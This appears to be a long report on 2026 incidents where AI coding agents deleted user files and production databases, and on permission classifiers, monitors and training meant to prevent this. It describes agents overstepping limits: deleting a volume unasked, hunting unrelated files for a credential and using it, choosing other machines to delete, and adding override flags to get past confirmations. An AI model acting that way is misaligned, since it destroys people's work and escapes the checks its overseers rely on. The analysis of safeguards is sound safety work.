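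Given the 17 percent figure, Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had been running Claude Code in full-access mode, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every prompt. It advised against using auto mode to replace careful review of important infrastructure. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, likewise presented it as a middle path with less risk than skipping all permissions.

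### A test with 1,053 people

That left open how many people read their prompts carefully. In the study it published in August, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to do coding work with Claude Code in a specially built environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

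| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

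Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who click through quickly see more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully when it touches real files. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Behavior in the test and at work would have to differ enormously to bring 13.6 percent close to 89 percent.

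I would be less confident about the 89 percent, or rather about what it says for ordinary use.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the tester's request, which makes them easy to catch for a classifier that compares actions with requests. In the March set, Claude was trying to do what the user wanted but went too far. Most accidental deletions are like this, so the 17 percent miss rate is probably the better estimate for them, even though its interval is wide.

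### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 for severity meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

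These are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 63 in each ended in serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the share would be 6.3 percent. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer or contain alarming attempts that the classifier blocked, the share would be 2.4 percent. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

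Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them to review high-stakes infrastructure work themselves, and some did. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production systems and checks each call by hand. If many people work this way, manual sessions will involve more production databases, and more harm to production systems, even if the reviewers do a good job.

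Some differences could instead make auto mode look worse than it is, such as longer sessions, which give an agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic found the same gap at every level of severity it tested, but this does little to rule out selection, which could affect every level. A convincing comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

Vorwerck also reports that about 10 percent of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May included a block by auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down. The figure includes mistaken blocks, so it can't show that on its own. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, a million calls at the March error rates would produce about 83 correct blocks and 4,000 mistaken ones.

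### Tests by outsiders

Two outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding work and reported the ones the classifier missed. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the classifier again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in material the agent reads could make it harm the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own automatic review.

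Most reported losses involve no attacker, so these results say little about how often auto mode would stop an ordinary mistaken deletion.

Beno (2026) published more independent evidence about classifiers of this kind in November, in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. Beno tested 22 decision models, which are small, fast models that answer fixed questions with probabilities and write no text. Beno did not test auto mode, though the paper cites a stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues. Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells a permission system built on such models, so this study also has a commercial interest behind it. However, it compares other companies' products, and Beno released the data and code.

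The test set had 2,643 invented tool calls, many of them harmless but designed to look dangerous, such as a dry run or a note that quotes a deletion command. GPT-6 wrote and labeled the calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled them again without access to the first labels. A decision model had to judge each call against a list of rules, for instance whether the call permanently deletes data or changes a production system.

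Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models detected 85 to 90 percent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 12 to 32 percent of the harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. For Jev 1.14, the model Beno's company eventually chose, detection rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent of the hazards, and false alarms fell from 77 to 12 of the 252 harmless actions. It answered in about an eighth of a second. On 320 calls from new scenarios, it detected 95.6 percent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 4 of 60 harmless actions.

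Better instructions thus reduced both kinds of error, whereas Anthropic's second stage had reduced one and increased the other. Jev's 98 percent against auto mode's 83 doesn't mean that Jev is better, because the tasks were different. Beno's models had to recognize that a command deletes data, which Anthropic's classifier usually managed even in the cases it got wrong. They didn't have to decide whether the user had agreed to the deletion. A system can avoid that decision by asking about every permanent deletion, but this brings back some of the prompts that people had stopped reading.

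Twelve false alarms in 252 is 4.8 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for auto mode in March. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Beno's harmless actions were deliberately tricky. Beno also warns against using the result to estimate how often the product would interrupt people in practice.

### From option to default

On August 7, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It stopped charging those subscribers for the classifier's extra computation. Large companies and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in default on every plan. A project's own settings file can't switch a user into auto mode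 or full-access mode, so downloading someone else's code doesn't loosen the checks.

Making auto mode the default was a bigger step than the opt-in sandbox of the previous October, but it was least likely to reach the users who would gain most from it. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch. A developer who always started in full-access mode could decline the offer and continue without checks, while one who had read every prompt under the old default would now start in auto mode.

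Anthropic's argument had also changed. In March it had compared auto mode with both careless and careful users, and conceded that careful users might be worse off with it. In August it compared auto mode with the average user, whom the experiment had shown to be a very poor reviewer. Both arguments can be right, because a default has to suit the people who never change it, and the available evidence suggested that prompts gave most of them little protection. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which helps only if they know a change is high-stakes before the agent makes it.

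The companies in Vorwerck's account used other safeguards alongside the classifier. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, including deletions of whole folders. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. Vorwerck reports that across all use of Claude Code, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These longer runs are much of the product's appeal, but they also mean that a user may learn of a mistake hours later.

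On October 22, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic's published measurements cover only Claude Code. They may apply less well to office work, where people rarely use version control; the family photographs that Claude Cowork deleted, for example, were not in a Git repository.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

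In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab. All the press coverage is based on the developer's post, which the developer has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

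Claude Code was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data and had finished most of the repairs without trouble, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One remaining job was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.

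The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. A script deleting such a copy should remove each link without touching the folder it points to. According to the developer's analysis, this script treated the links as normal folders and erased the files they led to, which were in the live project. The log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The rest were the developer's working files. The script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in after noticing the first few.

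The agent reported the damage. It told the developer to stop and read, and wrote "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline. This was more than most agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports had done, but the script had already finished, so the warning saved no files.

Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK says which permission mode was in use. Auto mode had been the default on several plans for about six weeks, so it may well have been on, but the developer could also have been approving commands by hand or running without checks. The case therefore can't count as a known failure of auto mode.

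Both kinds of check would probably have missed the error. A person reading the prompt would have seen a script for clearing out an old mirror, which was part of the job. Auto mode's classifier would have received the script's text and the user's request, which matched. But 614 of the folders on the disk were links, and the classifier doesn't receive the output of commands that might have revealed this. Anthropic has begun to fill this sort of gap, but only for Git commands that could discard uncommitted work. Before such a command runs, the classifier now receives the repository's current status, so it can identify what the command would destroy.

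A sandbox might not have helped either. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Even in a sandbox, the agent would have needed permission to change the live project, because its task was to repair that project.

Anthropic had already found the same mistake in its own code. Claude Code can create extra working copies of a Git project and remove them afterward. On Windows, removing a copy that contained a junction deleted files outside the copy. Anthropic announced a fix in its release notes in July, but the fix covered only Claude Code's own removal routine, not a script that the model wrote two months later.

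According to the same release notes, auto mode would also ask before deleting a folder if the folder's name was stored in a variable and the classifier couldn't work out the value. A variable is a placeholder that the shell fills in when the command runs. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blamed the deletion on a collision between variables and suggested that an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed.

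Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK reports that the developer recovered any of the 48,218 files. The script had also gone through the `.git` folder and damaged the project's stored history, which SC Media UK describes as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server, and other Reddit users were scathing about it.

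## Production data lost from April to October 2026, and why backups failed

Unlike the developer who lost 48,218 files, PocketOS, a small software company, believed it had backups. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, and the backups disappeared from the company's account at the same time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data on a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. Railway is a company that hosts applications and databases. The date of the incident comes from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of the other details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the day after the incident.

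The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model on sale and had written safety rules into the project's configuration. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate installation for trying out changes, when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a Railway token, a string of characters that a program uses as a password, in a file unrelated to the task.

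The agent then sent one request to Railway's API:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging came to use the production volume's ID.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but such explanations are weak evidence, as in Lemkin's case. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive Git commands that the user hasn't requested, though the rule did not strictly apply because deleting a volume is not a Git command. Crane concludes that such rules only advise the model, and that enforcement has to come from the services the agent connects to.

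A sandbox that cut the agent's commands off from the network, like the early Codex one on Apple computers, would have blocked the request.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up after the backup was made had no account in the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

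### How the data came back

Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

The data loss that made PocketOS famous was disruptive but temporary. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed that the data was back, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* on April 29.

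The exact time of the recovery is uncertain. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Cooper helped restore the data within an hour of engaging with Crane's thread. But in his post, Crane already quotes a reply from Cooper and complains that he still has no answer about recovery. ChatAI also gives the wrong date for the deletion, so its account of the timing deserves little weight.

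The recovered data probably came from Railway's "disaster backups", though Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. Railway keeps these at another site for every customer, in case it loses hardware or a whole data center. Crane's post suggests he didn't know about them. He suspected that Railway either had no way to recover the data or was trying to build one as he wrote.

### A token with more power than its task needed

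Crane and Abdelwahab describe the same token but disagree about who is to blame for its powers. Crane says PocketOS created it only to add and remove web addresses for its services. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete production volumes, and that every Railway token has unlimited power.

Abdelwahab disputes the last point. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's group of projects) or for one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when users created a token, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

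Abdelwahab is probably right that narrower tokens existed. But the three types differ in where a token works, and Crane also complained about what a token can do there. A token that manages a production service's web addresses has to work in production. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a project token could be allowed to change an address but not to delete a volume. The only finer permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for a login system for outside apps. If PocketOS had picked the narrowest token that suited its task, the agent might still have been able to delete the database.

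Railway promised to review how customers create tokens. Clearer labels could keep someone from picking the broadest token by accident, but they would not add the missing kind of limit. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply asked for keys with limited scope. Another said that people should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. That advice is sensible, but Crane thought his key was for web addresses and did not know it gave access to production data.

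PocketOS already kept staging and production apart, as Replit had started doing after Lemkin's loss. The separation did not protect PocketOS's data because one token worked in both environments.

### A deletion with no delay

If Crane had deleted the volume himself on Railway's website, Railway would have asked him to confirm and then waited 48 hours in case he changed his mind. The same deletion through the API happened immediately. Abdelwahab said this was because deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests without confirmation.

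Railway's staff knew that `volumeDelete` and the website handled deletions differently. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume and asked for any restore point. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee called sam-a replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website.

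That answer is hard to reconcile with the PocketOS recovery. If Railway keeps off-site copies for every customer, it may have had a copy of this volume too. Perhaps the employee didn't know about the disaster backups, or perhaps Railway restores from them only in exceptional cases. Crane's post had 4.5 million views by ChatAI's count, far more than a support thread gets.

After Crane's post, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through the API, but Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested making the user type the volume's name, or sending an approval request by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself, so only the approval request would do what he wanted.

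There is good evidence that agents get past confirmations. Prisma makes a widely used tool for managing the structure of databases. A post on its blog, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), describes how older versions of the tool and similar tools handled dangerous commands. When a program ran one with no person at the keyboard, the tool stopped with an error message that included the option for overriding the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed would then add the option. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables, because the project's settings pointed at the production database.

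A delay doesn't have this weakness. It doesn't require anyone to be present when the data is deleted, it doesn't interrupt scripts, and the agent can't shorten it by agreeing to it. However, someone has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane's customers would have noticed within hours, but the owner of a rarely used archive might not notice in time.

The delay also covers only volumes. In docrocket-mad's thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer reported losing bookings, customer details and financial records to a command run inside the database, which deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The command left the volume in place. The accepted reply described this as a very different situation from PocketOS, where the agent had deleted the volume itself. Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving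 forward" is fair for the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, but it does not extend to this command.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports any change by Cursor after the deletion.

### Backups that disappeared with the data

Crane's harshest criticism is that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data. He quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". In his view, these were not really backups, because they did not protect against the failures that matter most.

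Abdelwahab instead says that the API request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that belong to it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" on the website. The two descriptions could both be partly right. Either way, one request had left a customer on Saturday morning with no database and no copy they could reach. Railway now delays deleting backups too.

This can also happen on services other than Railway. Madden links to a case in which Claude Code deleted a database hosted by Amazon, along with its snapshots (saved copies of the database).

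A copy protects data only from failures that leave the copy intact and accessible. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), copies in other regions did not protect against the deletion, and the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud without a backup at another company.

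On May 20, 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google blocked Railway's account and took all of Railway offline. The Pragmatic Engineer republished the article because of this outage. A customer who had set up every backup Railway offers would presumably have been unable to reach any of them that day.

Railway's documentation now describes point-in-time recovery, a stronger option than scheduled backups. The database keeps a running log of every change, and Railway copies the log to separate storage, so a customer can return the database to any moment the log covers. For example, a customer who knows that a command deleted the tables at 8:45 could return the database to just before then. The customer has to turn on point-in-time recovery before the data is lost. The table compares the options based on these descriptions.

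| Safeguard | An agent deletes the volume | An agent deletes tables inside the database | The hosting company goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay | Works if someone notices in time | No help | No help |
| Scheduled volume backups | Recoverable during the delay | Return to the last backup | Out of reach |
| Point-in-time recovery | Log is outside the volume | Return to the moment before | Out of reach |
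| Copy at another company | Return to the last copy | Return to the last copy | Return to the last copy |

The last row assumes the agent can't also delete the outside copy. If the key to that copy is in a file on the developer's computer, an agent can find the key the way Cursor's agent found the Railway token.

### A live database in the place of a test one

At PocketOS, the agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. In the next well-known case, on July 28, 2026, the developer had deliberately given the agent access to production. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted a production database the same month.

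The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* collects reports about a Reddit user who was trying Claude Code with the new model Claude Opus 5 on a personal project. One report describes the user as a self-declared vibe coder. The project's live data was hosted on Supabase. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, and all 22 tables disappeared. The user wrote that this happened within ten minutes of starting.

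Madden explains why the command can be destructive, even though a "diff" normally only compares two things. Prisma changes a database through migrations, which are files of commands that it runs in order. To plan the next migration, versions before Prisma 8 worked out the combined result of the existing ones by replaying them all in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma emptied the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt, because it wasn't supposed to contain anything important.

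Prisma usually created the shadow database itself, but many hosting services didn't allow that, so their users had to supply an address for one. In this case the agent supplied the address of the production database, and Prisma emptied it as designed. The documentation warned that using the same address for both databases could delete everything, but Prisma did not check for this.

An approval prompt would have shown a command to compare two versions of a database's structure. Someone who knew Prisma well might have recognized the address, but a vibe coder would have been unlikely to. Auto mode wasn't yet the default in Claude Code, and it is unclear whether its classifier would have caught the error.

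According to the AI Incident Database, the developer later "recovered or rebuilt" most of the content, but not all of it. The entry doesn't give the share recovered from surviving copies or the share the developer had to redo, so the amount restored from backups is unknown.

Two days after the deletion, Madden published a post citing what appears to be the same case as a reason to move to Prisma 8. That version has no shadow database, since it plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of the structure without connecting to anything. It also has no command for emptying a database. Each database records which version of the structure it has, and Prisma won't run a migration planned for a different version. Madden wrote the post to sell the product, and the design must have been largely finished before July 28. Still, the change removes the cause of this loss, as Replit's second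 database removed the cause of Lemkin's, because there is no longer a field where an agent could enter the wrong database address.

Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools and not of the agents, but concedes in the same post that many developers give an agent their production database password for convenience, and that no tool can stop a program with that password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans a service that would back up the database and then run migrations for the developer, so the agent would hold only a token for Prisma's API. But PocketOS lost its database to an agent with an API token, so the protection would depend on what Prisma's token allowed.

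### The television season that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, newspapers reported a data loss outside software development. Mastiff, a Swedish production company, had finished editing a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on TV4 on November 22. Someone or something then deleted the edit from the server.

The first report, in the newspaper Aftonbladet, relied on unnamed sources. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized it on October 14. According to the report, the production company had given an AI agent access to the server, and the agent had deleted the whole project, many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know about the AI claim.

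The claim that an AI agent deleted the show spread faster than doubts about it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* led with the agent and speculated that its job might have been managing files. Further down, the article reported that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) tells the agent story as fact beneath a subheading that gives TV4's explanation.

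TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the channel's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. Örn, Prada and Priestley quote people from TV4 and the show's host, but nobody from Mastiff, which ran the server. TV4 would also prefer a less embarrassing explanation. Even so, a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources whose claim nobody has since supported. On the present evidence, this was probably not an AI failure and shouldn't be counted as one.

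The details of the loss are less disputed. The backup of the finished edit failed, but the raw footage survived. The editors could therefore recut the season, though this pushed the premiere into 2027. The outcome would have been the same if an agent had deleted the edit.

### What changes when a person makes the mistake

After nearly every one of these deletions, companies argue that people do the same thing, and the Swedish case supports that argument. Amazon made it about Kiro. Prisma has perhaps the best evidence. When a database's structure got into a state that older versions of Prisma's tool couldn't handle, the tool suggested a command that wipes the database. Madden writes that people deleted their databases this way before agents did.

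The argument is right about the last step. Railway's API would have carried out Crane's request as quickly and completely as the agent's, so we learn little about agents from the nine seconds. Every remedy that worked or would have worked, from the delay to the outside copy, also protects against a tired engineer's mistakes, and none requires a better model.

It is less convincing about the steps before the deletion. An engineer who meets a mismatched credential in staging might also delete something, but would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and use it without knowing what it was for or telling a colleague. Each of those steps normally takes a person some time, and they may have second thoughts along the way. The agent went through them without pausing long enough for anyone to object.

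Railway had put its confirmation and its 48-hour delay on the website, which people tend to use, while agents mostly send requests to the API, so the users most likely to misjudge a deletion were using the interface with the least protection. Railway also has its own agent, and Abdelwahab writes that it leaves every destructive change for the user to review. But one customer describes an incident that apparently happened a few weeks before the PocketOS deletion. In johanstivenrengifo's thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer says they asked that agent to look into a connection error, and it deleted the production database's disk and set up an empty one. Nobody from Railway replied in the thread, so the claim is unconfirmed.

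Abdelwahab also says that a person who realizes they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Some people hide their mistakes instead, but in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents usually did carry on after doing harm.

Scale is harder to judge. One administrator's bad habit affects only the systems they look after, whereas thousands of customers use the same model and may run into the same problem in the same week. Agents also bring in people, like the Supabase developer, who would never have managed a production database themselves. But a change to Railway's API or to Prisma protects every customer who uses it, which training one administrator can't do. Neither Abdelwahab nor Madden gives a rate of accidental deletions for people or for agents doing the same work, so it isn't possible to say which are more dangerous.

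A person also risks punishment for deleting data. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes an engineer in Beijing who deleted a company's AI models and training data to free server space for personal use. A court sent the engineer to prison and ordered damages. The comparison is loose because that deletion was deliberate, but an employee who deletes data through carelessness can still lose their job. An agent can't be punished in any way that helps the owner of the data. Crane contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway. Limits on liability like those that Hua and colleagues found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would leave a small company with little to claim.

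## OpenAI's training against destructive actions and the GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

Replit, Railway and Prisma all fixed the services and tools around the model. OpenAI also trained its coding models not to destroy users' work. It tested new models for this and published their scores, which rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to about 0.9 for GPT-5.5, then fell for GPT-5.6. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 2026, and within a week developers were reporting that it had deleted their files and databases.

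### What the avoidance score measures

The training began from OpenAI's observation that its coding models were more likely to attempt a destructive action when they came across changes the user had made during the job. OpenAI describes this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety document published with that model. For example, an agent halfway through a rewrite may find a file in a state it doesn't expect and run a Git command to restore the old version, which erases what the user had just typed there.

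OpenAI addressed this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and rewarded behavior becomes more likely. A second model simulated the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked. OpenAI rewarded the coding model if it did not revert them.

In the test, which resembles the training, OpenAI places user changes and data in the task environment where they are likely to get in the agent's way, and checks whether the agent overwrites them. The score appears to be the share of tasks in which the changes and data survive. The table combines figures from OpenAI's cards for the Codex models and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which added a second, stricter measure.

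| Model | User's changes survived | Changes survived and the task was done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

When GPT-5.5 came out in April, it reportedly scored 0.90 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI takes comparison values from recent versions of its older models, so small differences between cards mean little.

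The second measure is needed because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on the first. On the second measure, Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did as well as GPT-5.5. Sol overwrote more user data, but when it avoided overwriting data, it finished the job correctly slightly more often (53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for GPT-5.5).

Still, the share of tasks in which the user's changes did not survive rose from 12 to 17 percent. OpenAI had tested and released its earlier models with extra instructions telling them to be careful. For GPT-5.6, it stopped relying on such instructions and tried to train the caution into the model while also making it more autonomous. A good reason to prefer training is that an instruction can drop out of a long session. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the change for a similar reason, but called preserving users' changes a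 "scary place" for performance to go backward.

Both the model and the instructions changed, so the difference in scores could come from either or both. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of test tasks. A difference of 0.05 could easily be chance with 200 tasks per model, but it would be hard to dismiss with 1,000.

### A simulation of Sol at work

OpenAI got a second source of evidence, closer to real use, by simulating Sol's deployment inside the company before releasing it to the public.

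The simulation started from records of coding sessions by OpenAI staff, some with GPT-5.5 and some with an earlier version of Sol. OpenAI cut each session off partway through and had both models continue from the same point. The real systems had changed since then, so the models' commands could not run on them. Another model supplied the results instead, using a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of earlier tool calls and their outputs, and the original session.

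To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. Sol chose the simulated session 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

A monitor then read the model's reasoning in the last turn of each continuation and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Its examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, turning off monitoring, and uploading passwords or code to unapproved services. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had never observed Sol take one.

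Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI shows the rates in a chart and describes them in the text only as low. It found a similar increase when it monitored employees' actual use of Sol.

In one internal case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

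In another case, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to the other machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized this. Cursor's agent had done something similar at PocketOS in April.

OpenAI attributes this behavior to excessive eagerness and to reading instructions so permissively that the model treats anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. Anthropic's permission classifier is supposed to apply the opposite rule. OpenAI also suspects that Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings contributed, and observed that prompts urging the model to keep going could make the behavior worse.

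Some of the increase may reflect easier detection. In a separate test of its monitors, OpenAI found that Sol's planned deletions were easier to catch because Sol described them more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, not necessarily because they were more common. This could also have raised Sol's count in the simulation, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, given cases like the virtual machines.

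### The July reports

The card containing these findings is dated July 9, and OpenAI had published a preview version before general release. Users soon complained. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) dates the incident to July 12, while Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, puts the first reports on July 14.

The best-known complaint came from Matt Shumer, an investor, who reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files. Days earlier, in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he had called GPT-5.6 "an amazing model", though usually not as good as Anthropic's Fable. Bruno Lemos, a developer, reported losing a production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* covers both cases.

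Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. The deletions happened most often in full-access mode, without a sandbox or auto review, which uses a second model to check risky actions. Sol had tried to point the `HOME` variable to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

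On Macs and Linux machines, `HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory. Many programs look there for their settings and save files there. Pointing the variable to an empty temporary folder gives a test a clean start and protects the real settings, so the first step is a sensible precaution. It might look like this:

`export HOME=/tmp/test-home`

When the test is over, the agent cleans up:

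`rm -rf "$HOME"`

If both commands run in the same shell, the second deletes only the temporary folder. But a variable set this way is lost when that shell closes, so if the harness starts a new shell for the next tool call, `HOME` again refers to the user's real home directory, and the same cleanup command erases it. Sottiaux's post doesn't explain exactly how the mix-up occurred, but this is one easy way it could happen.

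Some coverage misreported the explanation. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes the model as clearing the variable, which would not have deleted anything. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls `$HOME` a temporary directory variable, but the problem is that it normally isn't one.

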